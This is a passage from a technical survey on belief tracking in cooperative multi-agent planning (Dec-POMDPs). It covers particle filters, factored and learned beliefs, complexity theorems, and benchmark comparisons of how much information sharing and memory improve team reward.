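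A simple way to check whether the sample is large enough is to run the filter several times with different random seeds. If the chosen action or the number of messages changes from run to run, the sample is too small. Computing time can also limit the sample size. On the larger soccer problem, which has 16,131 states, the filter took 9 to 15 seconds per step with 100 particles, compared with 2 to 2.5 seconds for the method that merges histories.

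### Weighted particles and large teams

An agent can make better use of its particles by weighting them instead of deleting them. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (Galesloot, Simão and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches in teams that share all their observations. Such a team needs only the joint belief, so each particle is a single state, but the number of joint observations still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

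An unweighted filter simulates one step for each particle, including a joint observation, and keeps the particle only if the simulated observation matches the real one. Suppose eight agents listen for the tiger, and six hear it on the correct side. A particle that has the tiger in its true position reproduces those eight sounds with probability 0.7⁶ × 0.3², or about 0.01, so about one in 100 such particles would survive.

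A weighted filter simulates only the next state for each particle, then multiplies the particle's weight by the probability of the real observation in that state, so no particle has to produce that observation by chance. The weights can still become so unequal that a few particles hold almost all the weight. Galesloot and colleagues measure this by the *effective sample size*, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 100 for 100 equally weighted particles, and 1 if a single particle has all the weight. When it falls too low, the filter draws a new set of particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights.

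Another method tried for larger teams keeps one particle filter per pair of neighboring agents. Each filter weights its particles using only its two agents' observations, so the weights stay more even. To draw a state, the planner picks a filter with probability proportional to how well its particles predicted the pair's observations, then picks a particle from it.

This method averages the pairs' beliefs, which introduces the error that Hill and Miller describe. Suppose eight agents form four pairs and all hear "left". Each pair has a belief of 0.845, so the mixture is also 0.845, but the exact joint belief is 0.999. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that filters with local observations cannot recover a joint belief that depends on all the agents. The mixture is underconfident, whereas conflation is overconfident, so a team using the mixture would keep gathering evidence that it already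 has.

Their tests combined these filters with planners that estimate the value of actions for pairs of agents. The planners handled a firefighting problem with 64 agents and a rock-sampling problem with six, up from 10 and two in earlier work. With a single filter for the whole team, weighting improved the reward in all three test problems. With one filter per pair, it helped clearly in a problem about catching a moving target and slightly in firefighting, but not in rock sampling. Reward also depends on the search for actions, so these results do not measure how accurate the beliefs were.

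### Separate distributions for separate variables

A state often consists of several variables, such as the fire level of each house in a street. For ten houses with three possible fire levels each, a full belief has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 numbers. A *factored belief* keeps one distribution per variable, or per small group of variables, and treats the groups as independent. With one distribution per house, it has 30 numbers. Messias, Spaan and Lima (2011), cited by Galesloot and colleagues, computed policies over factored beliefs for teams that share their observations.

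A factored belief drops the correlations between groups, so an observation about one group does not change the belief about another even when it should. Suppose two neighboring houses are equally likely to be both on fire or both untouched. The factored belief gives each house a 50 percent chance of burning, and therefore gives each of the four combinations a 25 percent chance, although two of them are impossible. If an agent then sees that the first house is on fire, its belief that the second is burning stays at 50 percent instead of rising to 100.

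Choosing the groups well can remove the error. In the tiger problem, the teammates' sounds are independent once the tiger's position is fixed. The tracker can therefore represent the joint belief exactly by storing the probability of each door and, for each door, the probability of each history that each teammate might have. With eight agents after five listens, the histories take 2 × 7 × 32 = 448 numbers, compared with about 69 billion for the full table over doors and combinations.

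This form also lets the tracker use messages. If a message rules out some of agent 2's histories, the tracker deletes them under both doors and multiplies each door's probability by the share of agent 2's probability that remains under it. This gives the correct belief about the tiger without forming any combinations. It is also correct for an uneven prior, because the prior enters only once. The tracker still needs the combinations to compute the separate joint belief that each one would produce.

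This shortcut, like the corrected version of conflation, works only if the state does not change. If the tiger switched doors with probability 0.2 after the first listen, the sounds the teammates heard would no longer be independent given its present position. Given that the tiger is now on the left, each teammate heard "left" with probability 0.62, and two teammates both heard it with probability 0.41, compared with 0.38 if the sounds were independent.

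### Learned belief models

When a problem is too large for any of these calculations, a neural network can learn to predict what the agents cannot see. The cooperative card game Hanabi was an early test of this approach. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and has to work out their hand from hints and how the others play. Researchers trained networks on records of play to predict the hidden cards, so that a search procedure could draw likely hands from the network instead of listing every possible one.

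*RBC* (Huo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a learned belief to teams whose observations and messages arrive late. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, computes the belief from what the agent has received. The belief is a set of numbers, but not a list of probabilities. If an input is late, a second network estimates that part of the belief from the memory alone. When the input arrives, the system recomputes the belief from the step the input belongs to up to the present. Agents also send each other short summaries of what they intend to do.

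They tested the system in simulated StarCraft battles. In the delayed condition, observations arrived about one step late on average and messages about five steps late. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Battle | RBC, no delay | RBC, delayed | Best other method, delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 80.1 | 9.3 | 8.9 |
| MMM2 | 92.9 | 62.2 | 28.1 |
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 48.7 | 46.7 | 44.9 |

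Only the decline in the third battle was slight, though Huo and colleagues describe all the declines that way. In the first, the team went from winning most of the time to losing nine times out of ten, and its lead over the next method is well within the error margins of about 3 points. The second battle gives good evidence that the system handles delay better than the alternatives.

Errors in a learned belief can be hard to notice because the network produces an answer whether or not it saw a similar situation in training. Abdelnaby and colleagues rejected learned methods for their search problem partly because a sudden increase in false alarms could take the network outside its training data. Teammates that behave differently from those in training could cause the same problem. In a simulation, researchers can check the belief by having the network predict what each teammate has observed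 and comparing its predictions with the record. In a problem as small as the tiger problem, they can compare the learned belief with the exact one. Huo and colleagues report only win rates, so their results do not show how accurate the beliefs were or how much of the gain in the second battle came from the exchange of intentions.

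## Judging whether exact tracking is possible and whether it is needed

Every approximation gives up some accuracy, so it matters whether a fast exact method could exist and whether it would help the team. Complexity theory has results on how fast exact methods can be. The benefit of exact tracking depends on the task, and designers can measure it on small versions of their problem.

### What the complexity theorem covers

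*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, by Bernstein and colleagues, proves that deciding whether a Dec-POMDP has a joint policy whose expected total reward reaches a given threshold is NEXP-complete. The result holds for any team of two or more agents, provided the horizon is shorter than the number of states. Without that limit, the problem is at least as hard. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in that class.

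Solving Dec-POMDPs optimally is NEXP-hard, so provably no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. In *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, Koops (2024) cites a 2003 proof by Rabinovich and colleagues that finding a nearly optimal policy is also NEXP-hard, but adds that solvers can often exploit a problem's structure to do better than the worst case.

If the agents share everything, the team becomes a single agent with a POMDP, and the same yes-or-no question is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Most researchers believe its hardest problems take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

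In the NEXP proof, the difficulty lies in finding the policies rather than executing them. Bernstein and colleagues start from a tiling puzzle, which asks whether a square board can be filled under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. They turn it into a two-agent problem where each agent learns one random location, bit by bit, and then has to name the tile that belongs there. The rewards are set so that the team reaches the threshold only if both agents answer from the same valid tiling. With 20 bits per location, the board has over a million cells, and each agent's policy has to cover all of them. Once the agents have a valid tiling, each just looks up its answer.

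The theorem therefore concerns finding a good policy, not updating beliefs under a policy that everyone knows. The difference in computation is large even in the two-agent tiger problem. A five-step policy for one agent specifies 31 actions, one for each sequence of up to four sounds. There are about 600 trillion such policies, and about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs of them. Once the team has settled on a pair, an agent about to choose its fifth action needs a multi-agent belief with only 32 entries, which it can compute without searching. The size of this belief still grows exponentially with time, but the number of policies grows much faster, because its exponent includes the number of sound sequences.

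Some papers blur this distinction or misidentify the source of the difficulty. Tessera and colleagues apply the theorem to belief computation. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) describes the problem as "NEXP-hard in the number of agents", but it is already NEXP-hard with two agents. In the proof, the number of agents stays at two and the size of the problem grows.

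### When the inference itself is hard

Research on how groups exchange opinions comes closer to the tracker's problem. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) considers agents who each receive one private signal about a state that never changes. At every step, each agent announces the state it considers most likely, and only its neighbors in a network hear it. Every agent knows the network, the accuracy of the signals and the rule for making announcements. Because that rule is fixed, the agents don't need to find a policy and only have to work out what the announcements imply.

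Exact tracking is easy in the first round. If there are two states and two signals, each agent's first announcement reveals its signal, and its neighbors can combine that evidence with their own. In the next round, an agent's announcement also reflects what it heard from others. Two of a listener's neighbors may have heard the same third agent, and the listener has to avoid counting that agent's evidence twice without having heard the agent directly.

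Hązła and colleagues prove that computing the right announcement is already NP-hard at this point, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm. Their proof uses a network in which some agents stand for the points of a graph and others for its lines. Each line agent hears the two point agents at its ends and announces 1 if at least one of them received signal 1. A final agent hears every line agent announce 1, so it knows that the points with signal 1 touch every line. How strongly this favors one state depends on the smallest number of points that can touch every line, and even approximating that number is NP-hard.

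*Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) strengthened the result to PSPACE-hardness for longer exchanges. Approximation is just as hard, because no fast method can reliably tell a correct belief near 0 from one near 1 unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast solution. More informative messages do not remove the difficulty, since the 2017 paper proves NP-hardness for agents that announce their full beliefs.

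These results apply only partly to tracking. As in tracking, the agents' behavior is fixed and known. The natural exact algorithm also resembles pruning. It lists every combination of signals, simulates what each agent would have announced, and deletes the combinations that do not fit the observed announcements. With two states and two possible signals, the bound on its running time is proportional to about 200 million for 10 agents and 900 trillion for 20. So almost certainly no fast exact tracker works for every network of robots relaying conclusions to one another.

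However, the proofs concern the worst case, with specially built networks and signals that arise with exponentially small probability. The results also measure difficulty relative to the size of a compact description of the network. A Dec-POMDP written out in full lists the probability of every joint observation, so its description grows exponentially with the number of agents. An algorithm that is slow relative to the compact description could therefore count as fast relative to the full one.

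Hązła and colleagues also identify networks in which the calculation is easy. If each agent directly hears everyone who influences what it hears, it can keep a separate list of possible signals for each neighbor. Each announcement shortens one list, so the agent never has to list combinations of signals. Asmar and Kochenderfer's MCAS has a similar layout, because the coordinator hears every teammate directly and each suggestion depends only on the teammate's own observations and the joint actions everyone knows. The difficulty would return if teammates relayed suggestions that already took other suggestions into account. The calculation is also easy if the number of agents that can influence any one agent stays limited as the network grows.

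### When the belief splits by agent

In some problems, the combinations disappear altogether. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, classify Dec-POMDPs by properties that make them easier, and two of these properties concern how the agents affect one another:

- **Independent transitions.** The state splits into one part per agent, and each part changes according to that agent's action alone. For two agents, the probability of moving from (s₁, s₂) to (s₁′, s₂′) is P₁(s₁′ | s₁, a₁) · P₂(s₂′ | s₂, a₂).
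- **Independent observations.** Each agent's observation depends only on its own part of the state and its own action.

Suppose two robots are trying to meet in a corridor with five cells. Robot 1 starts in cell 1 and robot 2 in cell 5. Each tries to move one cell towards the other, succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise stays where it is. They can see their own location but not each other's. After one move, the probabilities are:

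| | Robot 2 in cell 4 | Robot 2 in cell 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 in cell 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Robot 1 in cell 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

If robot 1 sees that it is in cell 2, it keeps the top row and rescales it to 0.8 and 0.2. If it sees that it is in cell 1, it keeps the bottom row and gets the same two numbers, so its observation gives no information about robot 2. In the tiger problem, by contrast, what one agent hears is evidence about what its teammate heard.

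Robot 1 can therefore track robot 2 on its own, with an update that leaves out robot 1's observations and actions:

b′(s₂′) = Σ P₂(s₂′ | s₂, π₂(s₂, t)) · b(s₂), summed over every s₂

After a second move in the same direction, robot 2 is in cell 3 with probability 0.64, cell 4 with 0.32 and cell 5 with 0.04. Robot 2 could have had four different histories, but robot 1 needs only these three probabilities. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that merging the histories is safe in problems like this one, where the agents' combined observations reveal the whole state. In these problems, each agent knows its own part of the state with certainty and has an optimal policy that depends only on that part and the time.

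If its teammates' locations are independent, a robot in a team of eight on a grid of 100 cells can track them with 700 numbers, compared with 10¹⁴ for a table of every combination of locations. It can find the probability of any combination by multiplying seven of them. Interchangeable agents also slow the growth in combinations with team size, but independence removes the need to store combinations at all.

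With noisy location sensors, the joint belief is still the product of the robots' individual beliefs if their starting positions are independent. If robot 1 is 70 percent sure it is in cell 2 and robot 2 is 60 percent sure it is in cell 4, the joint probability of those locations is 0.42. But each robot's list of possible histories can now grow with time, because its current reading no longer determines its location.

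The split fails whenever the agents share something uncertain. Goldman and Zilberstein give the example of two rovers pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides, where each one's movement depends on what the other does. They also exclude problems in which both agents observe something that neither controls, such as the weather.

Independence does not always make planning easy, because the reward can still depend on all the agents, as it does when the robots have to meet. The classes that Goldman and Zilberstein study range in difficulty from NEXP to P. The easiest include some problems with a penalty for each action and a reward for reaching a goal, which two of their algorithms solve optimally in polynomial time.

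### The policy that uses the joint belief

A joint belief is useful only if the team has a policy that turns it into a joint action, and computing that policy gets exponentially harder as agents are added. To look one step ahead from a single joint belief, a planner for a team that shares everything has to consider every joint action and every joint observation that could follow, which takes 6ⁿ belief updates in the tiger problem with n agents. The last column is for a planner with one leader, which also chooses among all the joint actions but receives only its own observations.

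| Agents | Joint actions | Belief updates with full sharing | Belief updates with one leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 36 | 18 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,296 | 162 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 1,679,616 | 13,122 |

For eight agents with full sharing, looking two steps ahead without merging any beliefs would take about 2.8 trillion updates. The PSPACE result does not mean that this takes little computation, because the result is stated relative to the size of the written-out model. For eight agents, the tiger problem's table of observation probabilities alone has about 3.4 million entries. A team could therefore be able to track the joint belief exactly and still have no policy that uses it.

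For small teams, however, the central policy can be much easier to find than a policy for agents that cannot communicate. Al-Husseini and colleagues compare the two in the two-agent tiger problem. At the ninth step, a team that shares everything has 65,536 possible joint histories and chooses one of nine joint actions for each. Agents that share nothing have 512 individual histories between them and choose one of three actions for each. Yet the researchers' solver found the best ten-step policy in under a second with full sharing and took 271 seconds without sharing.

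With full sharing, the solver can work backwards, choosing the best joint action for each joint belief separately and reusing the answer when two histories lead to the same belief. Without sharing, the best action after one agent's history depends on what its teammate does after each of the teammate's possible histories, so the solver can't choose the action for each history separately.

### Comparing full sharing with less information

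Before building a tracker, a designer can check how much the joint belief is worth by comparing the reward when all agents share their observations with the reward when one leader directs the team using only its own, as Asmar and Kochenderfer did. The difference is the value of the teammates' observations to that leader. The designer should repeat the comparison with each agent as leader, since some may have more informative observations. A leader that earns the same reward as full sharing has no reason to track what its teammates observed, but it still has to get its instructions to them.

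For agents that cannot communicate at all, the right comparison is with the best joint policy that uses only individual histories, and finding that policy requires an exact solver. Older solvers in this family choose the actions for all the agents' histories at a given step together, so at the fourth step of the tiger problem each partial policy has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, possible continuations. Koops's solver instead chooses an action for one history at a time. Each partial policy then has only three continuations, but the search has many more levels. Combined with merging and better estimates of future reward, this lets the solver handle longer horizons.

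Al-Husseini and colleagues extended this solver to teams that can share information only in certain places or after certain actions. The table shows the best achievable rewards.

| Problem | Steps | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars Rover, sharing at drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
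| Mars Rover, sharing at survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | 6 | 3.18 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

Any form of communication could add at most the difference between the last column and the "no sharing" column. In firefighting and box pushing, that difference is about 1 percent, so even a perfect joint belief would hardly help. In the tiger problem, full sharing quadruples the reward.

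The Mars Rover results show that where the agents can communicate also matters. At six steps, sharing at the drill sites, where two rovers have to work together, recovers almost all of the benefit, while sharing at the survey sites recovers none.

In the evacuation problem, aircraft and boats move patients from aid stations to hospitals. Sharing adds almost nothing to the reward over six steps but doubles it over seven. A test on a short version of a task can therefore miss a need for sharing that appears only when the agents have time to complete a joint job.

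Exact solvers can't go much further. Without sharing, the solver ran out of its 16 GB of memory on box pushing at five steps. For longer runs, designers can use an upper bound on the best reward instead. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**, Koops, Junges and Jansen compute one by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. Extra information cannot lower the best reward, so no policy without it can exceed the bound.

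They also search for good policies that use only each agent's last few observations, at most three. In box pushing over 100 steps, the best policy they found earns 2,433.5, and the upper bound is 2,453.4. Without communication between agents, even perfect tracking would therefore improve on this policy by less than 1 percent. The result is less conclusive for a problem in which two agents move around a grid. Over 50 steps, the best known policy earns 40.5 and the bound is 47.2, so either better policies exist or the bound is too loose.

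### Comparing with a small fixed memory

Agents may need to remember their own past even when sharing has little value. To test this, a designer can limit their memory and see how much reward they lose. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, give each agent a fixed number of memory states. These work like MacDermed and Isbell's labels, except that an agent's action also depends on its latest observation. With only one memory state, the agent acts on that observation alone.

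The algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. This can get stuck on a poor joint policy, because an agent will not switch to a better plan that only works if its teammate switches too. To avoid this, the algorithm at first gives extra weight to high rewards, even improbable ones, and it changes each policy gradually.

The table compares the results over 100 steps with those of the best policies from two history-based methods and with the upper bounds from Koops, Junges and Jansen.

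| Problem | 1 memory state | 2 | 3 | 4 | Best history-based policy | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | −123.0 | 120.3 | 145.1 | 152.0 | 170.9 | 206.4 |
| Box pushing | 2,228.6 | 2,352.2 | 2,410.7 | 2,421.3 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 |
| Mars Rover | 252.6 | 252.0 | 253.9 | not run | 249.9 | 265.7 |

In Mars Rover, agents with no memory earned more than the best history-based policy and at least 95 percent of what any policy could earn without communication. In box pushing, they earned 91 percent of the upper bound on that value, and 99 percent with four memory states. Agents that do not communicate therefore have little to gain in these problems from tracking their teammates' histories, although in six-step Mars Rover they would still gain about 8 percent from sharing everything.

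The tiger problem is the exception, because agents that remember nothing do very badly on it and each extra memory state helps. It is also far smaller than the other two problems, with two states and two observations per agent. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the number of states is a poor guide to difficulty and that the field needs benchmarks that require more memory.

Small differences between the columns mean little. The algorithm finds a policy that no single agent can improve, which may not be the best joint policy, and each figure is the best result from five random starting points. In Mars Rover, policies with two memory states scored slightly lower than policies with one, which could not happen if the search always found the best policy. In the tiger problem, some of the gap between the score and the bound may come from the search or the bound, so the gap is not a precise measure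 of how much memory the agents need.

### Trained agents that do without

Most teams that learn by trial and error never compute a belief. Each agent's neural network maps observations to actions, and recurrent networks also keep a memory of earlier steps. Tessera and colleagues tested whether such agents learn to track their teammates and found that the agents often succeed in a simpler way.

In one game, four agents each choose an action and predict what the others will choose at the same moment. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbors, and the team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Recurrent networks scored 9.97 and networks without memory scored 9.59. Networks that received no observations still scored 8.94 and 9.23. The agents had settled on fixed patterns of actions while training together, so they could predict each other without observing anything.

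These patterns failed when the researchers replaced two of the agents with unfamiliar scripted ones, and scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8. The researchers then trained new agents alongside scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. The recurrent networks learned to work out where their partners were in the cycle, while networks without memory did worse and those without observations failed. The recurrent networks could therefore infer what their partners would do, but they learned to do so only when the task required it.

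The researchers also compared networks with and without memory on three common benchmarks:

- In the two-player version of the card game Hanabi, the two kinds of network scored almost the same.
- In MaBrax, where several agents each control part of a simulated robot's body, the networks without memory did better. In some versions of the task, even agents without observations made progress.
- In SMAX, a simulated battle game based on StarCraft, the recurrent networks did much better. Its designers had changed an earlier version after finding that agents could win many battles while ignoring their observations.

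This is weaker evidence about the need for tracking than a comparison with an exact optimum. Equal scores from networks with and without memory show that memory did not help with that training method, but a method that tracked beliefs explicitly might still score higher than both. Tessera and colleagues used a single training algorithm, in which each agent learns separately. In Hanabi, they also let the players see the entire discard pile, so the players did not have to remember the discards.

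Tessera and colleagues call for benchmarks in which agents can succeed only if they use their observations and remember enough to reason about their teammates. Until such benchmarks are common, a high score on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that a team has learned to track what its members know.
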